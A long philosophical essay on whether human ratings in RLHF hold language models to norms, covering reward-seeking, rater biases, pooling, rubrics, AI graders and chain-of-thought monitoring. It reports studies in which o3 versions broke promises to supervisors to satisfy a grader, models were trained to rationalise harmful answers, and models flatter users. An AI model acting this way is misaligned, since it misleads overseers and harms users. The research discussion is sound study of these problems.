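A language model receives nothing comparable to the grain a pigeon eats in a conditioning experiment. The training algorithm uses the score to calculate a change in the weights, and the score need not appear in any text the model processes. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner draws on this to argue that a trained system will not necessarily pursue reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Someone who enjoys pizza with friends may come to want pizza and friends without aiming at the brain signal that reinforced the habit. Turner doubts that training will usually produce a "reward optimizer", which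 he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They may disagree less than it seems, since Turner later added a note limiting his essay to one family of algorithms. That family includes the algorithm used for InstructGPT, so his argument still covers the kind of training described here.

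The difference between eating grain and having one's weights changed matters less on Skinner's account than it might seem. The textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* notes that he avoided explanations that rely on subjective mental states. On his account, a pigeon need not enjoy or understand its grain for conditioning to occur. Thorndike requires slightly more. He defines a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Grain meets this definition, but a score would meet it only if the model acted in order to score well.

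There is now some evidence that models can come to do this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

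A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after documents saying the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after documents saying it rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. In separate coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions differed much less from earlier ones when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

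This counts against confidently expecting trained models not to pursue reward. It doesn't directly test Turner's claim, because in the 87% case the rewarded choice also completed the task. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The released o3 may behave differently from versions without safety training. Turner has since accepted that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, which gives training a chance to strengthen thoughts about reward. His point about the mechanism still holds, because the update works whether or not the model registers the score.

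The experiment also shows that the models differ from pigeons in what can change their behavior. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' choices with documents, without rewarding either choice. A pigeon's pecking depends on the grain it has had, and nobody can change it by describing a new feeding schedule. In this respect the o3 versions were more like factory workers, who do respond to a notice announcing a new rate of pay. But such a notice tells workers what will earn money, which may not be what they ought to do.

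### What does the update select?

When "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gets a low score, training changes weights that also help produce other sentences, so it cannot remove that sentence alone. The effect depends on what the model could already do. The update might strengthen a line of reasoning such as "the largest city isn't always the capital, so consider where the government sits," which would also help with Canada and Turkey. It might instead strengthen a tendency to name a less famous city, which would also correct the answers for Canada and Turkey but might lead the model to name Lyon as the capital of France. The comparison between Canberra and Sydney favours both patterns equally, so the gerrymandering objection is also a practical problem for engineers.

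Pigeons generalise too, but Skinner reports that pigeons trained to peck at a light of one wavelength pecked considerably less when the wavelength changed by only ten nanometres. A language model can generalise across much more abstract similarities because pretraining has already exposed it to the ways people argue, concede and make excuses, so a score can select among whole ways of talking.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then trained both the copies and the original model to break that rule, with another language model as a judge that rewarded helpful answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The rule-trained copies learned more slowly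 but ended up giving harmful answers about as often as the original model.

The reasoning before those answers was very different, however. The rule-trained copies argued before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often seems to have treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Because of the earlier training, similar rewards produced similar conduct but different reasoning.

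The experiment does not establish whether the reward worked through the reasoning. The excuses may have led to the answers, or the model may have learned to give the answers and written excuses first because its earlier training made them likely. In either case, a consequence changed how often a behaviour occurred, but calling this conditioning leaves out much of what changed, because the behaviour may include a style of justification as well as an answer.

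### Causes and sanctions

A rating could still be a sanction even though the formulas explain why "Sydney" becomes rarer without mentioning correctness. If such an explanation ruled out sanctions, it would also rule them out between people. A sufficiently detailed account of Anna's hearing and memory could explain why she says "Canberra" at the next dinner without mentioning entitlement, but Carla would still have challenged her claim.

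In Thorndike's account of how children learn to talk, a baby makes many sounds, and its companions reward those they accept as words, so the baby makes them more often. A father who beams at "dada" reinforces the sound and also treats it as the right word for him. Skinner's pigeons got grain after a fixed number of pecks, and he mentions piece-rate pay as a human example of this schedule. The pay keeps the worker going much as the grain keeps the pigeon pecking, but it is also owed to her. If her employer stops paying, he wrongs her, whereas the pigeon whose tray Skinner disconnected merely stopped getting grain. The difference comes from the agreement between worker and employer, which does not show up in a record of how often she works and gets paid.

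So a rating could still be a sanction even if training has a causal explanation, but its effect on the model is not enough to make it one. Arai and Tsugawa give essentially the same two formulas when they connect training on human ratings with norms. The formulas would be the same whether the rater preferred "Canberra" because it is true, liked the sound of it, or tossed a coin. They contain scores and probabilities but nothing that represents a right to make a claim. If a low rating treats an answer as incorrect, that must be because of what the rater was doing when she chose between the two answers.

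## Do raters judge what a model is committed and entitled to say?

The first test for a sanction is whether the person reacting is applying a norm or only saying what they like. A rater who chooses the Canberra answer over the Sydney answer could be doing either, depending partly on what the developer asked her to do.

### What developers ask of raters

Developers collect ratings in several formats. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists a yes or no to one answer, a ranking of several answers, and free text about how the model could improve. The usual criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An honest answer, in this sense, gives accurate information and expresses a suitable degree of uncertainty, so an answer that presents a guess as fact falls short even if the guess is right.

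*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares the looser instructions given to raters for some well-known datasets. For HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, users vote between two models' answers. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

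The most exacting questions are the ten yes-or-no questions that Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) wrote for raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One is whether the answer is factually incorrect, regardless of what the request said. Another is whether it contradicts itself, which is close to asking whether a speaker has taken on incompatible commitments. A third is whether it oversteps what a chatbot may do, for example by giving opinions or acting as if it were a person.

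None of the ten questions is about whether the answer had any grounds. Hosking and colleagues drew partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, which include not saying what you believe is false and not saying what you lack adequate evidence for. The ten questions cover falsehood but not lack of evidence, which is the part that concerns entitlement.

### Three grounds for the same label

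Suppose three raters, Dana, Emil and Farah, all choose the Canberra answer over the Sydney answer. Dana doesn't know what Australia's capital is but finds the Canberra answer better written. Emil knows the capital is Canberra and marks the Sydney answer as inaccurate. Farah doesn't know the capital either. The reason given for Sydney was its size, and the reason given for Canberra was that parliament sits there. Farah thinks size is a poor reason, and that a speaker with nothing better had no right to claim that Sydney is the capital.

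They differ in what would make them change their minds. Emil would have to withdraw his verdict if Sydney turned out to be the capital. Farah could stand by hers, because the Sydney answer would still be a guess, but she would have to withdraw it if she had overlooked a good reason in that answer. Neither discovery would give Dana a reason to like the Canberra answer less. So Emil and Farah pass the first test, and Dana fails it.

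Only Farah is judging entitlement. If Emil voiced his opinion at dinner, it would be enough to challenge Anna, since Carla challenged her just by saying "It's Canberra." But a rater doesn't address anyone, and Emil could judge a sentence printed on a cereal box the same way.

A different pair of answers would distinguish the three raters. Suppose one answer says that Canberra is the capital because it lies inland, and the other says that it is the capital because parliament sits there. Everything in both answers is true, so Emil has no reason to prefer either. Farah prefers the second, and Dana picks whichever reads better. A developer who has only the comparison between Canberra and Sydney has three identical labels and can't distinguish the raters from them.

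### What pooling removes

A reward model usually learns from many raters. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists what the reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology, her culture and the interface she used. Dana's taste, Emil's knowledge and Farah's scrutiny all raise the score of the Canberra answer, and nobody can recover these reasons from the score.

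Pooling can also change the verdict when raters disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual way of pooling preferences is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose five raters compare every pair among three answers. Three know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and two believe it is Sydney.

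| Answer | Three raters who know | Two raters who are mistaken | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra." | first, 2 points each | last, 0 points each | 6 |
| "It's Sydney." | second, 1 point each | first, 2 points each | 7 |
| "I'm not sure." | last, 0 points each | second, 1 point each | 2 |

Sydney wins even though three raters, a majority, know it isn't Australia's capital. Those three prefer a wrong answer to an unhelpful one, and the points this preference gives Sydney decide the result.

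Ben and Carla each kept their own score for Anna, but a reward model replaces the raters' separate scores with a single list that may match none of them. Developers sometimes reduce disagreement by choosing raters who agree with each other. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI did this for an early model and reached 76% agreement, while Anthropic's raters agreed 63% of the time. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show that raters share grounds, since Dana, Emil and Farah agree completely on different grounds.

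Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more worried about judgments of harm. If most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype, they will outvote the few who do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the raters whom the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The first proposal treats some raters as better placed to judge than others, as Ben did when he ignored Carla's challenge because he thought she was hopeless at capitals.

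### What ratings track in practice

Hosking and colleagues tested what real raters respond to. One group of crowdworkers answered the ten questions about 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors did.

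Even the raters who answered explicit questions did not judge each standard separately. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request. The raters correctly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression and then find errors to match it. If so, a rater can report that an answer broke a standard when she mostly just dislikes it.

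In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less assertive, and checked some of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This doesn't establish that assertiveness caused the higher quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

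A confident tone is one way to claim authority, and listeners such as Ben usually grant it without asking for evidence. But a rater is supposed to check. If she accepts "Sydney" because it sounds sure, she credits the answer as well founded when it has no grounds.

Ratings also depend partly on whether an answer agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using these descriptions correctly predicted the raters' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about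 six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

In a further experiment by Sharma and colleagues, raters, like Farah, had to weigh reasons without being able to look up the facts. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers saw one answer that argued for it and another that corrected it and explained why. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's conversation, so the wrong answer was not flattering them. Some probably found its argument convincing, since Sharma and colleagues had selected the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each wrong answer. A rater like Farah can therefore apply the right norm and still be misled, because a good argument can make a model seem entitled to a false claim.

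Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether raters prefer agreement even when it is inappropriate. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, but the difference was only 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

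Their breakdown by type of claim gives more evidence about the raters' reasons. Raters who simply like agreement should favour it whether the user is right or wrong, while raters who judge accuracy should favour it when the user is right and mark it down when the user is wrong.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
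| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The Chatbot Arena voters seem to enjoy agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators seem closer to applying a standard. The comparison is imperfect because the valid and invalid claims in the table have different subjects, but the datasets also differ on the same kind of invalid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect ratings may lead some raters to pick what they personally prefer and others to act as evaluators.

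One result comes close to a judgment about entitlement. When users made inadequately supported claims about themselves, the Community Alignment annotators tended to prefer the less agreeable answer, by 7.7 points. Nobody had refuted these claims, so the annotators may have been marking answers down for endorsing them without grounds. This result covers only one category in one dataset, and the other two datasets had too few such cases to compare.

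### Norms for a role

Developers often describe RLHF as aligning models with human preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this misdescribes what raters provide. In their view, a rater is usually judging something like how well a response follows the instructions, rather than choosing an answer for her own use. They call this a judgment of "goodness-of-a-kind". A dog show judge makes such a judgment when she ranks poodles by the standard for the breed, whether or not she wants a poodle. A rater's preference likewise derives from a standard such as accuracy or harmlessness, so it is evidence of that standard, and a machine can use it to learn an approximation of the standard.

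Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should aim at the standard itself. People's preferences change over time, conflict across situations and are sometimes objectionable, so something other than preference has to settle which ones a model should satisfy. They propose norms suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate them.

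This describes the instructions for HH-RLHF better than it describes voting on Chatbot Arena, and the crowdworkers who confused relevance with accuracy did not follow their instructions very well. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good reply to the second point. If the developer asked Dana which answer was more accurate and she chose by style, she misapplied a norm, much as the guard did when he beat the woman who was carrying the right leaf. If the developer asked only which answer she liked, there was no norm for her to misapply. So the instructions can make a careless rating a mistake, if the rater accepts them as the standard for her work.

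A norm for assistants is still not a norm for making claims. If Anna had told her friends that she didn't know the capital of Australia, she would have taken on no commitment and lost no authority. Among the errors that Hosking and colleagues studied, declining to answer lowered a model's ratings the most. They also found that instructing models to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Raters had good reason to mark refusals down, because an assistant that declines reasonable requests is a poor one. But a model trained on such ratings may learn to say more than it has grounds for.

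It is also debatable whose norm raters apply. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) object in *Reading the Room* that RLHF and similar methods align models with individuals or aggregates of individuals, not with the norms that a group enforces among its members. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, raters do apply a shared standard, but in practice the developer has usually written that standard and hired the raters to apply it.

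### Ratings of things nobody recognises

The American philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty at a talk by the writer Brian Christian, which *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* transcribes. Christian had described an early experiment in which people watched pairs of videos and chose the one where a simulated robot came closer to doing a backflip. Paul pointed out that this worked because the raters knew what a backflip was. When an entirely new kind of thing appears, such as the internet or a pandemic, people may not be able to classify it, and their earlier judgments of what is better may no longer hold. She distinguished this from ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the possibilities but not which one is actual.

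Raters like Farah would have trouble judging an argument in a field that has no settled standards yet. Farah could not tell a good reason from a bad one, so her label would be weak evidence about entitlement. This problem doesn't arise with the capital of Australia, because raters know what a capital is even if they don't know which city it is.

A commenter on the transcript went further, saying that in some cases several outcomes are acceptable and a person settles what she prefers by picking one, rather than reporting a preference she already had. Paul's own book concerns a related kind of change. Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's definition of a personally transformative experience, which includes experiences that substantially revise a person's core preferences. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes cases like these, in which the experience changes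 the person, from those in which the choice itself does.

If a rater's choice creates her preference, a developer who treats the label as a report of an existing preference has misunderstood it. This could easily be the case when she chooses between a brisk tone and a gentle one. She would also fail the first test, because when she chose there was no standard by which she could be wrong. The objection has little force for claims of fact. A rater who chooses "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may grow fonder of that answer, but it is still wrong.

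### Critiques, rubrics and AI graders

Farah could express her verdict much better in words than by clicking on the better answer. She could write that the largest city is often not the capital and that the answer gave no other reason, which would show which claim is at fault and how to fix it. Training the model to revise its answer in light of her critique preserves this information, but it is lost if someone first converts the critique into a number.

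A rubric sets the grounds for a grade in advance. Its author could require every factual claim to have adequate support, and Dana's taste would then be irrelevant to the grade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome methods based on written principles because they make it more explicit that the target is a norm. Such criteria also seem practical. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to study agreement has separate labels for false claims and claims that merely lack support. Its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The grader assesses whether the user's claims have support, but a developer could assess the model's claims in the same way.

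An explicit norm can still be a bad one for making claims. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric lowered the grade of answers that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A grader that followed this rubric would prefer the answer "Sydney" if the user already believed it.

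Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of a small Llama model, one with each of 20 such rubrics and others with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The effect is small, and they had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. A rubric still has an advantage over a set of clicks, because anyone can read the sentence about factual errors and object to it.

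It is harder to say whether an AI grader itself applies a norm. It can output "The answer gives no adequate reason for its claim," which is what Farah would write. To pass the first test, it would also have to treat some things as showing that its verdict was mistaken. A developer could paste in a counterargument, and the grader might well output a different verdict. But the grader is a language model too, so we would have to ask whether it had accepted a correction, just as we do when a model apologises for "Sydney".

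In ordinary training, nobody argues with the grader, and its score goes straight into the calculation. The grader may be better compared to a speed camera. The camera doesn't treat speeding as wrong, but the authority that set the limit and issues the fines does, and it can cancel a fine when the camera was faulty. Developers likewise treat a grader's verdicts as correct or incorrect when they repair it for misreading a rubric. On this comparison, a norm lies behind an automated grade as long as somebody is prepared to correct the grader.

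### Grading an answer without its reasoning

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders not see this reasoning, even though it might seem necessary for assessing the model's reasons. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models whose reasoning was accidentally exposed to graders during some of their training.

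The rule is meant to keep the reasoning informative for monitors, separate systems that look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. A monitor can catch this more easily than cheating the model never mentions. If a grader penalised such statements, training might remove them and leave the cheating.

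This rule limits the assessment of entitlement less than one might expect. Carla could not read Anna's thoughts, but she only needed to know whether Anna could give a good reason when challenged. On MacFarlane's reading of Brandom, how Anna had arrived at the claim made no difference to her score. A grader that sees only the answer can still assess the reasons in it. It can't check whether those reasons helped produce the answer, which matters for honesty but not for whether the reasons are good.

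Monitors do read the reasoning, but to predict behaviour rather than to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, often forms of misbehaviour such as deception. A chain of thought could be excellent evidence of what a model will do even if it is a terrible argument for what the model says. For example, "The user seems to think it's Sydney, so I'll say Sydney" lets a monitor predict the answer confidently but doesn't entitle anyone to assert it.

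If a model answers only "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a grader has no reasons to assess. Carla would have asked Anna for some. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions makes it easier to monitor, so an automated system can ask such questions too, but there the replies are used to predict behaviour. To assess entitlement as Carla did, a grader would have to ask the model why it says Sydney and let the grade depend on whether the reply is a good reason.

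## Does negative feedback hold the model to a norm?

Emil, the rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, applies a norm when he marks the Sydney answer inaccurate. But people can apply a norm to a thing without holding it responsible. A butcher who finds that his scales read 50 grams heavy judges the reading incorrect and adjusts them. A customer who has paid too much holds the butcher responsible, not the scales. Philosophers disagree about whether a low rating treats a language model like a speaker who has said something false or like scales that need adjusting.

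### The argument that a low rating is a sanction

Arai and Tsugawa compare the model to a speaker. Their argument has roughly five steps.

1. A model trained only on text has no senses, so it cannot compare a sentence with the world.
2. Whether its output is correct must therefore depend on something public, namely its exchanges with people.
3. In training, raters judge which outputs are better, and the developer adjusts the model to match.
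4. A low rating treats an output as one the model ought not to have produced, which makes the rating a sanction in Brandom's sense.
5. People and models therefore share a practice, and within it they establish what is correct for a model to say.

A critic might object to the fourth step that ratings only change a model's dispositions, since training is entirely a physical process. Arai and Tsugawa answer with the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between external and internal points of view, which they take from a paper by Sapalski. Hart imagined an observer who watches traffic without knowing the rules of the road. From this external point of view, a red light is a sign that cars will probably stop. Drivers take the internal point of view and treat the light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Both descriptions fit the same traffic, so Arai and Tsugawa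 conclude that a computational process can also be a normative practice.

This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that training has an internal side for the model. Most processes, such as the tides, have only an external description. A process has an internal side only if somebody uses the norm as a standard for their own conduct. Raters do this when they follow their instructions, but the argument still has to show that the model does too.

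### Can the raters be wrong?

The fifth step restates their consensus theory of truth, which cannot allow that raters who all believe in Sydney are wrong.

Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and they expect the model to come to believe it. They also expect a model to start giving unethical answers if raters keep marking the ethical ones down. They say that people can easily distort truths in these ways. But to call this distortion, they must assume that the truth does not depend on what people feed the model, in which case the feedback does not establish it.

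Arai and Tsugawa could reply that the relevant consensus is larger than one panel. They draw on the tradition of the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who tied truth to what inquirers would agree on if they investigated for long enough. On that view, the Sydney raters are wrong because a little more investigation would change their minds. But actual ratings then lose the role that Arai and Tsugawa gave them, because each rating becomes one person's guess, possibly wrong, about what inquirers would eventually agree on.

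Another reply uses a view of truth that they accept elsewhere in the paper. Following Brandom, they hold that calling a claim true expresses a commitment to it rather than describing how it corresponds to the world. A rater who says "It's true that Canberra is the capital" is talking about Canberra, not about what raters agree on. Anyone can add that the raters all think it's Sydney and are wrong. This view allows for mistaken raters, but it also makes the consensus theory unnecessary.

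Brandom's later work offers a third solution: the world has a conceptual structure of its own, and raters are accountable to it. Arai and Tsugawa can't easily adopt this solution, because they list this thesis as a point of tension between his philosophy and their account, and they side with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who criticised it.

It would be better to drop the fifth step and keep the fourth. Emil's low mark would then treat the Sydney answer as incorrect without making it incorrect. This is closer to Brandom's view, and it means a mistaken rating can still be a sanction. But the argument would no longer show that the model shares a practice with anyone, because the butcher also treats a reading as incorrect when he adjusts his scales.

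### Do commitments require experience?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models within normative practices, but the models don't take part in those practices. Taking part, they say, requires experience, accountability and intentionality (having thoughts and purposes of one's own). In their view, RLHF only resembles reason-giving, because the model doesn't understand the reward as a reason, cannot reflect on whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for what it outputs. If a model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", any responsibility for the claim belongs to the person who operates the model and interprets its output.

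Their formal framework avoids the problem with mistaken raters. For a user in a situation h, they compare two sets of propositions. One contains what a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and the other contains what people would take the model's output to mean. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if everything in the model's set is also in the human set. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" fails because reliable texts don't support it, and Floridi and colleagues count every such failure as a hallucination. A sound answer can still be false, however, if the texts themselves are wrong. The human benchmark is fallible in this framework, as ratings ought to be in an account of training.

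An answer can also be true but unsound. One of their examples is a support chatbot for Klarna, a payments company, that helped a user with Python code although its reference material covered only customer service. Calling this a failure is close to saying the answer lacked entitlement. But one can judge a text this way without holding its source responsible, as Emil could with a sentence on a cereal box.

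Floridi and colleagues appeal to Brandom's view that speakers give and ask for reasons, undertake commitments and answer for them. They add that such commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states. An inferentialist, who explains meaning by which claims follow from which, does not have to accept this addition.

Intentionality is the clearest case. Brandom explains what a thought is about by the role of claims in giving reasons, not the other way round. Arai and Tsugawa note that this lets them ask how a model uses language without first settling whether it has a mind. If having thoughts about Sydney depends on taking part in the practice of giving reasons, a critic can't use the lack of such thoughts as an independent reason to exclude the model. The critic would first have to show that the model takes no part in that practice.

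Experience plays little part in Brandom's theory. His parrot presumably sees red, but it makes no claim. Brandom does want a practice to include reports of what people observe, but he explains these as reliable responses that also change the score. A model connected to a camera might produce reliable responses. Floridi and colleagues would answer that a camera image is only another human-made representation. That objection matters if words need direct contact with things, but less if observation only has to be reliable.

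A better argument for requiring experience is that nobody can punish a thing that has nothing to lose. This is plausible for beatings but less so for internal sanctions, because if Carla's challenge takes away Anna's entitlement, it does so whether or not Anna minds.

An inferentialist must accept the requirement of accountability, but whether the model is accountable is in dispute, so neither answer can serve as a premise. The remark that the model doesn't understand the reward as a reason is more useful. It doesn't depend on any view about consciousness, because a score isn't a reason. "Parliament sits in Canberra" is a reason to withdraw the answer "Sydney", but a score of 0.4 is not. If somebody adjusted a person's brain by that amount, that person wouldn't have received a reason either.

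The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Brandom counts a beating as a sanction even though it isn't a reason, so a low rating could also be a sanction without giving the model a reason. The papers still disagree about whether the norm applies to the model, as the rule about the leaf applies to the intruder, or only to the people who use the model.

### Norms in the training text

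In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, the philosopher of language Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that words get their meaning from the norms that govern their use and don't need a connection to things in the world. People who observe those norms leave patterns in what they write, and he thinks a model can pick up the patterns from its training text and infer the norms. Floridi and colleagues credit him with the claim that RLHF and similar training bring models into norm-governed practices, but he mentions reinforcement learning only when he reports the view of Mollo and Millière, who think it can connect a model's words to things in the world.

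Gubelmann develops this by extending a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. Bender and Koller say the octopus will fail when the other islander asks for advice on fighting off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann adds another pair of islanders who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. After listening to them for long enough, the octopus could give good advice without ever having seen a stick.

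If he is right, there is a standard for the model's claims that the raters did not set. The training text links the word "capital" with the seat of government and places the Australian parliament in Canberra. So raters who reward "Sydney" push the model away from what the text supports, even if they all agree.

The text also contains people's mistakes, and Brandom would object that any body of text fits many different norms. Gubelmann could reply that the text shows people correcting each other as well as using words. For example, a forum thread records both a mistake and a sanction when somebody writes "No, it's Canberra" and the first poster thanks him. This helps, but corrections also fit many patterns, as the guard's beatings do.

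Even a model that inferred the right norms might not be bound by them. An anthropologist could learn from field notes that the tribe beats people for entering the hut without a leaf, and predict every beating, without having to carry a leaf herself. In a footnote to his appendix, Gubelmann says that following a norm, rather than just acting in accordance with it, requires being able to decide not to follow it. For factual claims, this often means being able to lie.

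Floridi and colleagues say that models cannot really lie, only hallucinate. That distinction is harder to defend given the o3 versions whose promise-keeping depended on documents about the grader. But the experiment shows only that a model can break a norm under some conditions and follow it under others, not that the model decided to do so. Gubelmann himself leaves open whether models can understand meaning.

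### A position rather than an ability

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) treats having commitments as a matter of holding a position in a practice, so no test of a model's abilities can show that it has any. Similarly, a lawyer watching a trial from the public gallery doesn't become a juror by reasoning well about the law.

He argues that people and models hold different positions in the interaction. Only people enforce standards of correctness on a model's output, only people bear commitments and accountability, and an output has standing only if a person takes it up. He regards these differences as structural and says they hold however capable the model is, although people are more likely to forget them as models improve.

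His reason for ruling out tests of behaviour comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, as the philosopher Saul Kripke interpreted it. No fact about an isolated system determines which rule it is following. But the same is true of an isolated person, and deployed models are not isolated, since people challenge them all day. The argument is a good reason to look at the practice around a model, but it doesn't establish what position the model has in that practice.

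His case therefore depends on his three conditions, which are less secure than he suggests. Anna's claim also needed listeners to take it up, since it would have changed nobody's score in an empty room. And it is not obvious that only people enforce correctness. If a user types that the capital is Perth and the model outputs "It's Canberra", the output functions as a challenge. Fenoglio would say it counts as one only if the user treats it as one, but the same could be said of Carla's challenge, which Ben ignored.

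The condition about accountability has better support. Floridi and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Courts, at least, hold the company accountable rather than the chatbot. But liability doesn't settle who made the claim, since an airline may also have to pay for a false statement made by one of its clerks.

Using his argument against Arai and Tsugawa would also be circular. He says that to undertake a commitment is to take part in a practice of reciprocal assessment, in which others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences of losing entitlements. Whether a low rating sanctions the model is then part of the question of what position the model holds in that practice, so we can't assume that it holds none in order to conclude that the rating is no sanction. His argument works better against people who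 infer from a model's fluent answers that it must be a participant.

Users sometimes treat models as committed to what they have said, for instance by typing "But you said it was Sydney." If a practice confers positions such as commitment, this treatment should give us some reason to think the model is committed. Fenoglio regards it as projection. He may be right, but he then needs to distinguish being treated as committed from being committed, and to explain when such treatment is correct. The fact that users treat models as committed cannot by itself provide that explanation.

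He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position in the practice. He denies only that a model could gain one through its own abilities. So even on his view, people could end the asymmetry by changing their institutions, though he doesn't describe an arrangement that would be enough.

### Caring about being wrong

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, holds that a speaker must care how others assess her contributions and take part in assessing theirs. He is more cautious than Floridi and colleagues about denying that models have intentions. He finds it too convenient to dismiss models on that ground, since fine-tuning and prompts may give them goals of a sort.

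In July 2024 Piwek informally tested two chatbots by asking them to multiply two large numbers and then challenging their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when the user was clearly wrong. GPT-4o offered to recompute after each challenge. Piwek thought neither behaved at all like a speaker who cares about her contribution.

The test is small and the models are old, but the two responses also differ. Someone who concedes every challenge is no longer defending a claim, whereas an accountant who cared a great deal about her figures might well recompute them whenever a client objected. Such behaviour is weak evidence for or against caring. Piwek also defines speaking as a contribution by a person, which excludes models before any test. His second requirement, that speakers assess others, is easier to apply to models because many are now used as graders.

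### Recognition in both directions

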